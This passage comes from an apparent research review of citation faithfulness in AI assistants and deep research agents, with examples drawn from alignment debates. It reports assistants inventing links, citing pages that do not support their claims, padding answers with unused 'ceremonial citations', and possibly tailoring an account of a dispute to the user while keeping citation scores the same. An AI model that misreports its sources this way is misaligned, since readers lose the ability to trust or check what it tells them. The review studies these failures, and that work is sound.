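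This happened for 2.9% to 14.8% of statements, depending on the set of questions. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57%, because Khan and Bhuyan used a different model and also counted answers that did not repeat the copied words. They confirmed that the model would not have cited the altered passages for those statements without the copied words, which the original experiment did not check.

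Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their results could also be explained by the instruction to answer only from the passages, which might lead a model to cite the cartoon summary once it contains the words. The test also can't show whether the model learned the answer in training or took it from the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage. It is good evidence that matching words make a passage more likely to be cited, but weaker evidence about where answers come from.

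Training models to give correct answers doesn't seem to make them cite sources more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None cited measurably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The study could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

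van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. The decision relied heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the question and the document. These were short factual questions, but a similar habit could cause trouble in alignment debates, where critics constantly name the people they criticise.

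A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to verify a sentence. Faithfulness matters more when the evidence is changing. A model could describe the debate over scheming as it stood when its training ended, then cite a 2026 paper that happens to agree with each sentence. Every citation would pass a support check, but the answer would leave out whatever the paper added to the debate.

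### How far to trust the checker

The correlation of 0.62 between DeepTRACE's model judge and human labels comes from 100 support checks. If the judge and the human labellers had each found support in half of the checks, they would have agreed on 81. At that rate, they would disagree on about 15,000 of the roughly 80,000 judgements in the audit.

An AI judge's errors can lean in one direction, so they don't always cancel out. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. Both labelled each pair as full, partial or no support, and their labels matched 56% of the time. The human judges chose "no support" for 2,338 pairs, while GPT-4o chose it for 1,211.

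The human judges also made mistakes. When another person rejudged a sample of the cases where they disagreed with GPT-4o, the new label matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original human label 31% of the time. Some of the original judges had overlooked supporting text in the middle of a passage. GPT-4o and the human judges still ranked the competing systems in a similar order, so a checker can be useful for comparing systems even if it is unreliable on a particular citation.

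Newer or more expensive AI judges may not be better at checking whether citations support claims. Leung and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 624 claims with citations, many of them deliberately faulty. The models' scores for judging support, which penalise both missed and wrongly accepted citations, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 out of 1, and the differences were within the margin of error.

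Expert judgments are also an imperfect standard. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports on their own subjects, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have missed many of the errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four further rounds, in which they compared the existing label and its justification with evidence from an AI agent that disagreed. This improvement suggests that people are better at judging a written case for a label than at producing the label from scratch. The task was harder than checking one cited passage, because the specialists had to consult the wider literature.

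#### One set of answers, several error rates

Goo and colleagues measured how much the share of citations judged unsupported depends on the checker. Four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families answered questions that required several scientific papers, using the prompts of two literature-review systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, or a simpler baseline. Five automatic checkers then assessed the same answers. The share judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and stricter checkers gave higher figures.

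The team also ran the checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled.

| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The strictest checker rejected three quarters of the good claims, so many of the citations counted in the 18% figure were probably flagged wrongly. The most lenient one accepted nearly half of the bad claims, so its figure of 3% is probably too low.

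Checkers also disagreed about which citations were bad. In a sample of 300 cited sentences, the published percentages imply that AttrScore flagged 13 and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only five sentences flagged by both. The paper's measure of agreement on flagged citations is twice the overlap divided by the total number of flags, which gives 2 × 5 / (13 + 20) = 0.30. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.30 across the three pairs of checkers compared. Agreement on supported citations was 0.90 to 0.96, as expected when the checkers accept most sentences.

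These figures are uncertain because there were so few flags. But AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged fairly similar numbers of sentences, so a difference in strictness can't explain most of their disagreement. An editor who reviewed only the sentences that one of them flagged would miss most of those the other flagged.

#### A guaranteed catch rate

Goo and colleagues' remedy is conformal prediction, a statistical method that can guarantee how many unsupported citations an imperfect checker catches. It starts with *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported. The checker gives each one a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the source supports the statement. The software sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the *k*th score as its threshold, where

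*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the share of unsupported citations that the user is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. The software then flags every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, *k* is 90. If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the combined scores. In 90 of those ranks it falls at or below the threshold, so the software has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. This holds even for a poor checker, though it will also flag many good citations.

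The guarantee fails if the new errors are harder to spot than the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using passages from the right paper that did not answer the question, which are fairly easy to reject. They then tested it on 71 harder cases, in which the passage was on topic but contradicted the claim. The threshold was meant to catch 90% of errors but caught only 37% of these. Raising it to catch 90% of them would flag about 46% of the citations in the systems' answers.

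Wrong citations in alignment answers are likely to resemble the harder cases, because a critic's essay discusses the same claim as the work it criticises, in much the same words. Developers would therefore need labelled examples from alignment answers to set the threshold. Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 citations from the system being checked.

### Finding where an error entered

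Checking a finished report can reveal a bad citation without showing which part of the system caused it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source deep research systems. In these systems, searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers write notes from that material, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

The method starts with a sentence in the report that its citations fail to support. A model judge compares the sentence with everything the agent that wrote it had received. If that agent introduced an error, the trace stops. Otherwise, the judge finds the input text behind the sentence and repeats the test on the agent that wrote that text, until it finds an error or reaches an original document. There are four types of error:

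- **Hallucination:** the agent's input does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the sentence relies on input that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had citations, but the agent's sentence has none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some citations but dropped others that the sentence needs.

For example, a researcher's notes might cite the o3 paper for its main result and mention the Olmo 3 replication without a citation. If the orchestrator combines both findings in one sentence and cites only the o3 paper, the error counts as uncited input.

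The table shows the results for Nvidia's AI-Q on 20 research questions. The middle column comes from a sample of each agent's output, including output that did not reach the final report.

| Agent | Output with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Searcher, extracts | 3.8% | – |

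About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a smaller model, all of the errors came from the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations, often a precise statistic that the cited source did not contain.

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator but caused far fewer of the final errors, partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The method also tends to attribute errors to the later agent. It works backwards and stops at the first error found, so if both agents damage a claim, only the orchestrator's error is counted. Using an uncited note also counts as the orchestrator's error, even if the researcher lost the citation. The 84.7% is therefore a better measure of where a developer could have stopped the errors than of where they began.

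Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q: telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations, and replacing the researchers' notes with extracts from the original pages. Each fix raised the share of sentences with adequate citations from about 65% to 70% without noticeably reducing the quality of the reports. The paper calls this share "citation recall". It differs from citation thoroughness because a sentence needs only one adequate set of citations. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The labels produced by the tracing also exactly matched human labels for only 76% of 50 sentences.

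This method would not catch a dispute that a researcher left out of its notes, because every later sentence could still match its input.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, come closer to detecting such omissions. Besides checking claims, they group the retrieved passages by meaning, rank the groups by relevance to the question, and penalise an agent for ignoring a highly ranked group while using lower ones. On 100 deliberately difficult tasks, the penalty ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce's agent to 0.48 for Grok's, where 1 is the worst possible score. Despite having the lowest penalty, Salesforce's agent had the highest rate of claims with the wrong citation, 21%.

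Even this measure could miss a dispute. An argument and its rebuttal often have similar wording, so the software may put them in the same group. It counts a group as used if the agent drew on any passage in it, so an agent that used the counting argument and ignored Belrose and Pope's reply could escape the penalty. Grouping passages by the positions on a position map would be more suitable.

### Statements that are hard to check in alignment writing

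None of these studies tested checkers on alignment debates, where many important statements are not simple facts. A summary of a long argument may have no single supporting passage. Goo and colleagues' checkers split a source into overlapping 600-character windows and accept a claim if any window supports it. An accurate one-sentence summary of Carlsmith's counting argument could fail in every window because the argument's premises and conclusion are pages apart. Checking each step against its own passage would help, but someone must then confirm that the steps fit together as the summary describes.

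Paraphrase makes the right passage harder to find. Goo and colleagues used word matching to find the source of answers about scientific papers. For the half of answers that shared the most words with their source, it ranked the right passage first 89% of the time. For the quarter that shared the fewest, it did so 30% of the time, and the best language model did so 53% of the time.

Software that splits an answer into separate statements can misrepresent conditional claims. Carlsmith argues that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power later, a wide range of goals would lead a model to perform well. A careless split produces two statements, one of which asserts that performing well is a good way to gain power. The checker might then reject an accurate answer, or accept an answer that dropped the "if" because the rest of the sentence appears in the source. The condition has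 to stay in the same statement as the claim that depends on it.

**Claims of absence** are hard to check because there may be nothing to cite, a known difficulty listed in *GANDR* (2026), a paper on a citation checker for legal answers. For example, "No experiment has shown that reinforcement learning produces schemers" may be true even if it appears in none of the cited papers. The o3 paper can support the narrower statement that its own experiments could not identify schemers. The broader claim requires a literature search, and the answer should include what that search covered.

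**An author's implied view** is even harder to check. Evan Hubinger views current models favourably but worries about future ones, so an assistant might infer that he thinks today's training methods will fail on more capable systems. That inference is reasonable, but some readers would label it supported and others partly supported. Most disagreements in Thakur and colleagues' study involved the "partly supported" label. The assistant can avoid the problem by reporting Hubinger's two stated judgements and marking anything further as its own inference.

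## Measured citation errors in web search, news, medicine, law and science

Published error rates for cited answers range from about 3% to more than 50%. Much of that variation comes from whether researchers counted links, citations, statements or whole answers, though the systems also differ. None of the studies below covered alignment.

### Links that do not open

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the page exists. In April 2026, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the links that ten systems gave in answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). When a link failed to open, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A copy meant that the page had once existed and the link was only out of date. If there was no copy, they counted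 the link as invented.

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed to open, and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Links | Did not open | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
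| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions together produced roughly 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues think these models may have generated addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. The higher rate seems to come from one product rather than from deep research in general. Gemini's agent produced about nine in ten of the two agents' invented links, while OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than the search models did on average. Gemini's agent gave 113 links per question, so a typical report would have contained about 15 invented ones.

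The paper reports 53,090 links for this test, but the ten systems' links add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes links from systems that the researchers later excluded.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as conservative lower bounds. This is doubtful, because their method counts a link as invented if the real page has disappeared and the archive never saved it, so gaps in the archive raise the rate. Their rates of links that don't open are more plausibly too low, because they left out pages that refused automated visits.

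A second test used 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 returned 168,021 links, of which 8.2% did not open. The rate ranged from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology questions. The researchers took these links from the search records that came with each answer, so they may include some that a model found but never cited.

About 18% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, a discussion site that restricts automated checks. The researchers opened some of these links by hand, found that they worked, and counted all the Reddit links as working. Counting them all as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's rate of dead links from 8.5% to 26.7%.

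Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links. The team had opened a sample of unclassified links from the earlier test in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. At that rate, the corrected figures would rise by about one or two percentage points. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that it had already flagged.

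### Working links to the wrong evidence

A link can work even if the page doesn't support the sentence citing it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) scored working links and factual support separately. The team, from the accounting firm PwC, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. Software paired each sentence with its citations, fetched the pages and recorded whether each link worked. The team used a model to judge whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

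| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a few links in one of these reports will nearly always find a working page on the right subject, but that is poor evidence that the page supports the sentence that cites it. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

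The support scores may be too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a paragraph described Carlsmith's counting argument without a link and then cited Belrose and Pope's critical reply, the judge would test the description against that reply. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about, although the team had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

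The paper describes 130 questions, but the sample may also be smaller than that. It states that models produced a cited report for 83.3%, 93.3% or 96.7% of the questions, and those percentages are possible with 30 questions but not with 130.

Some of the questions came from DeepResearch Bench, which also supplied the 100 questions used by Rao and colleagues. They report that the benchmark's own measure of citation accuracy gives systems between 78% and 94%. The two papers give very different impressions of deep research, but they tested different systems and used different rules for pairing sentences with sources.

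#### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many times two models could use their search tools.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The percentages are the share of citations whose page supported the facts. Links kept working and pages stayed relevant at every depth. The team's explanation is that models lose track of which facts came from which source as material accumulates. Alternatively, a model with more material may write longer passages and more specific claims, which fail this test more often. The percentages at two calls may also rest on few citations, because an agent that searches twice has little to cite.

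This result matters for disputed subjects because a deep research agent may need many searches to find the reply to a well-known argument, and by then it may match claims to sources less accurately. For example, it could find Belrose and Pope's essay on its fortieth search and then cite it for a claim that Carlsmith made.

#### Supported by which sources?

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, also asked whether the supporting source deserved trust. In the second half of 2025 they took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. They put each claim to four assistants in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to check the claim and three from a user who already believed it.

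A model judge rated 86% of the statements in Perplexity's answers as supported by the cited sources, compared with 85% for GPT-5, 83% for GPT-4o and 74% for Qwen Chat. These scores are much higher than those in the PwC study, partly because the test was easier to pass. A cited statement needed support from only one of its cited sources, and an uncited statement could draw on every source in the answer.

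The researchers then looked up each cited website in a database of ratings for news and information sites. Of the sites with a rating, 71% to 86% counted as credible, at most 2.3% counted as unreliable, and the rest had mixed ratings. GPT-5 had the lowest share of credible sources, although its statements were almost as well supported as Perplexity's.

The user's stated belief changed citation support by no more than about one percentage point for any assistant. GPT-4o cited unreliable sources slightly more often for believers, 2.7% compared with 1.8%. In the search and medical studies by Chen and Choi and by Wong and colleagues, leading questions had much larger effects on which side of a debate appeared. An assistant could therefore change its account of a dispute to suit the user while its citation score stayed the same.

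These measurements are noisy. For Qwen Chat's health answers, for example, credible sources supported 80.8% of statements, but sources of any kind supported only 77.3%, when the second figure should be at least as high. The judge was given only the five most relevant excerpts each time, so it may have received better ones when the software searched only the credible sources.

### News

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) found a significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions.

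Sourcing was the most common cause of significant problems (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Including minor problems, 81% of answers had at least one problem.

Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants had one in 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34% instead of 45%, and the rate of significant sourcing problems would be about 18% instead of 31%.

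The questions also included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users wouldn't make. This gave the assistants an extra way to fail, and several wrongly claimed that a broadcaster had published nothing on a subject. Journalists also judged how assistants had treated their own employers' work. They knew that work well, but the broadcasters are in a dispute with AI companies over its use.

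Even so, the examples show what the failures look like. Perplexity listed nine sources for an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, including one about a 2012 mumps outbreak, but used only three of them. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

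Some questions were much harder than others. For example, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Orbán question requires an assistant to say who holds which view and on what grounds, as most questions about alignment do. But assistants did worst on the two questions about Donald Trump's trade war and the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, probably because the facts kept changing.

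In the BBC's own part of the study, 37% of the assistants' answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in a test the BBC published in February 2025. Over the same period, refusals to answer fell from 3% to 0.5%.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, staff checked the answers to 22 questions about British public life. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. Some answers presented old information as current, or described the rules in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact uses its own five criteria, so its results can't show whether the 45% figure has changed. But repeating the questions daily exposed inconsistent answers, which asking each question once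 would miss.

### Medicine and law

Rao and colleagues cite SourceCheckup, a system for checking medical references, described in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. In that evaluation, models without web access gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time, while models with retrieval did not invent any links.

When Rao and colleagues tested three models that could search on health and medicine questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links did not open, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This does not contradict SourceCheckup, because a link that doesn't open may point to a real page that has moved.

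Vykopal and colleagues found better results on health than on most other subjects, with cited sources supporting 77% to 89% of the statements, depending on the assistant. All the questions concerned claims that fact-checkers had already examined, so good sources were easy to find, but they would be harder to find for a doctor's question about a rare condition.

Models writing references from memory seem to invent far more of them on subjects that have been written about less. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% to 29% of those on two less-studied conditions, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. Alignment is also a small field, so a model working from memory might do badly there, though search should help.

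In law, invented references became notorious in 2023, when a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for submitting a brief with fictitious cases from ChatGPT. In a 2024 study of what models knew about federal court cases, Rao and colleagues reported that the rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on district court cases, which again suggests that they struggle with obscure material.

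These rates are out of date, and they come from models answering without retrieval. A legal research tool that searches a database of real judgments should rarely invent a case, but it can still cite a real case for a rule that the court did not adopt. Lawyers have to read the judgment to catch the second kind of error, just as a reader of an answer about alignment research has to open the cited essay.

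### Science

Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the references it gave from memory and GPT-4 invented 18%. Systems built for scientific literature, such as OpenScholar and PaperQA2, instead retrieve papers and cite passages from them, so the main question becomes whether the cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

OpenScholar's developers answered that question with a fixed automatic checker, while PaperQA2's used human graders, so the two systems' published scores are not comparable. In July 2026, Goo and colleagues tested both designs with the same checks, so those results can be compared when the checker and threshold are the same.

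| Design | Citations flagged, average of four models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 2.5% | 0.8–4.0% |
| OpenScholar's prompts | 3.3% | 1.2–6.4% |
| PaperQA2's prompts | 6.1% | 3.2–9.5% |

More elaborate prompting did not reduce the number of flagged citations, and PaperQA2's prompts may have increased it. The four open models worked from a fixed set of passages, so the figures don't measure how well OpenScholar or PaperQA2 perform as their developers run them.

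One flagged sentence was about AI. The model had written that a certain kind of fine-tuning might need further "RL-based alignment" to work best, but the passage it cited only compared fine-tuning with retrieval. None of the other passages supported the sentence either. Goo and colleagues found that most correctly flagged claims had no support in any of the passages, so changing the citation would rarely fix them.

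### How often people's citations fail

An error rate of 10% means little unless we know how often people make the same error. For dead links, Rao and colleagues cite two studies of human writing. One found that more than 70% of the links in the *Harvard Law Review*, and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the cited material. The other found that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 had disappeared.

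These rates are higher than any assistant's, but the links had years to stop working. Rao and colleagues tested answers from 2025 within about a year, so assistants' links fail much sooner. An invented link also never worked, while a person who copies an address from an open page knows that the page exists.

Invented references are much rarer in published papers. Rao and colleagues describe an analysis of 2.2 million references in 56,000 papers, in which 1.07% of the papers, about 600, contained invalid references. If each of those had only one, the rate per reference would be about 0.03%, roughly a hundredth of the lowest rate of invented links in the table of search systems. The rate would be somewhat higher if they had several each.

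Even that rate is no longer purely human, because researchers use AI to write. The share of papers with invented references at three computational linguistics conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. In a survey connected with the larger analysis, 87% of researchers said they always verified references from AI, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

The human counterpart of an unsupported statement is a **quotation error**, in which a journal article cites a real paper that does not support what the article says. Reviewers measure these errors by reading the cited papers. Their rates aren't directly comparable with the 23% to 61% of citations that failed for the commercial models in the PwC study, because a model judge produced those figures under its own rules. Goo and colleagues' strictest checker rejected most of the good claims it saw, so it would give even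 a careful human author a high error rate.

In a fair comparison, the same checker would assess human and AI writing on the same subject without knowing which was which. For alignment, researchers could take published literature reviews and ask an assistant to write about the same questions from the same sources.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The table compares the main results, each expressed as a failure. It covers only systems that could search or had sources to read, so it leaves out the legal result.

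| Subject | Study | Unit | Failures | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | Rao and colleagues | Link | 3–13% apparently invented; 5–18% did not open | Software |
| Web research | Onweller and colleagues | Pair of sentence and citation | 23–61% unsupported (commercial models) | Model |
| Debunked claims | Vykopal and colleagues | Statement | 14–26% unsupported | Model |
| News | EBU and BBC | Whole answer | 45% had a significant problem; 31% in sourcing | Journalists |
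| Medicine | Rao and colleagues | Link | 5–17% did not open | Software |
| Medicine | Vykopal and colleagues | Statement | 11–23% unsupported | Model |
| Science | Goo and colleagues | Cited sentence | 3–18% unsupported | Five automatic checkers |

Someone reading down the column might conclude that assistants are far worse at news than at science. But the news figure counts whole answers, and a long answer has many chances to fail. If each of an answer's *n* statements fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

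share of answers with at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each statement has a 5% chance of failing independently, the chance that a 20-statement answer contains at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At the same rate, 23% of five-statement answers and more than 99% of 100-statement answers would contain a failure. Two researchers checking the same 20-statement answers could therefore correctly report different error rates, 5% if they count statements and 64% if they count answers with at least one failure.

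The formula can also convert a failure rate per answer into a failure rate per statement. If each news answer contained 20 statements, a failure rate of about 3% per statement would be enough for 45% of answers to contain at least one failure.

In Vykopal and colleagues' study, 14% of Perplexity's statements lacked support, and in the EBU and BBC study, 15% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem. The similarity is misleading because the first figure is a share of statements and the second is a share of answers. If 14% of statements failed independently, about 95% of 20-statement answers would contain an unsupported one. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study must therefore have been counting something rarer, or more serious, than a single unsupported statement.

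Failures are rarely independent. An assistant that misreads one important source may get five sentences wrong in the same answer and none in the next. At the extremes, a 5% failure rate could mean either that 5% of answers were wrong throughout and the rest had no failures, or that every 20-statement answer contained exactly one.

GPT-5's unreliable sources appear to cluster somewhat in the same answers. It cited about 20 sources per answer, and about 2% of its rated sources were unreliable. If these were spread at random, roughly a third of answers would contain at least one, but Vykopal and colleagues found disinformation sources in 15%. The comparison is rough because the 2% figure excludes unrated sites, and "unreliable" and "disinformation" may not cover exactly the same sources.

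The error rate per statement helps estimate how much checking an answer needs. The share of answers with a serious problem matters more to someone who will read only one answer. Neither measure is enough for a disputed question, where one wrong statement such as "most researchers now agree" can mislead a reader more than several wrong dates.

### Which results carry over to alignment

AI assistants probably also give unsupported citations when they report on alignment research. Such citations appeared in every subject that researchers tested, and nothing about alignment should make an assistant match sentences to sources more carefully. The exact rates are much less likely to transfer, because they depended heavily on the model, the checker and the length of the answer.

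How often an assistant invents links should depend more on the kind of assistant than on the subject. A chatbot that searches a fixed library can copy each address from its records. A general assistant might write an address from memory, and forum addresses are easy to get wrong. A LessWrong post's address contains a string of random-looking characters as well as the title, so a model could get the title right and still produce a dead link. Link-checking tools should catch most of these mistakes if the forum doesn't block the tools.

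Paywalls should block fewer citation checks in alignment than in medicine, because many alignment papers, posts and essays are free to read. But an old personal blog can disappear before anyone archives it, and Rao and colleagues' method would then count a real source as invented.

A checker for alignment answers should treat every forum comment as a separate source, which these studies did not do. A forum page may contain an essay, fifty comments and the author's replies. If an assistant links to the page and the checker reads all of it, a commenter's claim can count as support for a sentence about the essay. The checker would record a working link, a relevant page and a supported fact, although the essay's author might reject the claim. Broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study made the related complaint that assistants cited readers' forums where they should have cited articles.

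**Long essays** are a problem for checkers that read only part of a page. The relevance check in the PwC study used the first 5,000 characters, perhaps 800 words, and an essay on AI risk may have an introduction longer than that. The check could then mark a correct citation to an objection near the end as irrelevant, which would make the measured error rate too high.

Source credibility ratings carry over worst to alignment research. Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of their credibility figures, and their measure of support from credible sources fell to zero for some answers that relied on them. A specialist forum or a researcher's blog could easily be unrated, so this method would penalise an assistant for citing the essay that first made an argument and reward it for citing a newspaper's summary. Site ratings are also too coarse for a forum, because they give a careful experiment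 and a careless comment the same score.

Some of the news errors are less relevant to alignment research. Most alignment arguments don't change by the hour, so an assistant has more time to find good sources than it does after an earthquake. But the mistaken inference about Musk could happen in any subject. An assistant that searches a corpus without Belrose and Pope's essay might report that nobody has answered the counting argument, when it has only failed to find an answer in that corpus.

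## Crediting a position to the right person, date and strength

An answer can attribute to a researcher a view they don't hold, even when its link works and leads to a relevant page containing the answer's exact words. A support check doesn't establish who was speaking, when, or how sure they were.

### Whose words are they?

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed two researchers who disagree about how soon AI will surpass people. According to the transcript, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he began by telling Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Kokotajlo believed AI was "likely to kill us all within the next few years". Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially, but that he did not think everyone would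 probably be dead by then. An assistant that credited Kokotajlo with Patel's version could cite the interview, and a software search for the quoted words would find them.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that an AI "timeline" can count down to, including when people can no longer change course, when AIs are visibly in charge, and when everyone dies. Patel's paraphrase replaced one of the earlier events with everyone's death.

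Patel wasn't hostile, and Kokotajlo was there to object, but nobody can interrupt a critic who paraphrases opponents in an essay. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil, the other guest in Patel's debate, describes a **software-only singularity**, which he finds unlikely. In this scenario, AI becomes able to do AI research and then improves its own software in a feedback loop, without needing many more chips. Erdil presents its supporters as thinking that we "only need a little bit more progress" because AI is already fairly good at coding and reasoning, "narrowly conceived". That last phrase is a critic's qualification. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues made their own case in November 2026, their main evidence was an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. An assistant that relied on Erdil's version of the argument would leave that evidence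 out.

### Arguments that an author only explores

An assistant could also credit the software-only singularity position to Erdil himself, because his essay explains it. The essay contains at least five answers to how long powerful AI will take, and only one is his own median.

| Time from April 2025 | Where the figure comes from | Erdil's position |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 years | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | Reports it |
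| 7–8 years | Nvidia's revenue keeps growing at the same percentage rate | Expects growth to slow |
| About 20 years | Erdil's median for AI doing all remote work | Holds it |
| More than 100 years | The economist William Nordhaus | Reports it |
| Centuries | Nvidia's revenue keeps growing by the same dollar amount | Rejects it as too pessimistic |

For the second row, Erdil estimated that people worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year from jobs they could do remotely. He then calculated when the revenue of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, would reach that level if its growth never slowed. He gave full automation of remote work within ten years only about a 30% chance. But if a retriever returns only the passage with the calculation, the assistant could write that "Erdil expects AI to automate remote work by 2033".

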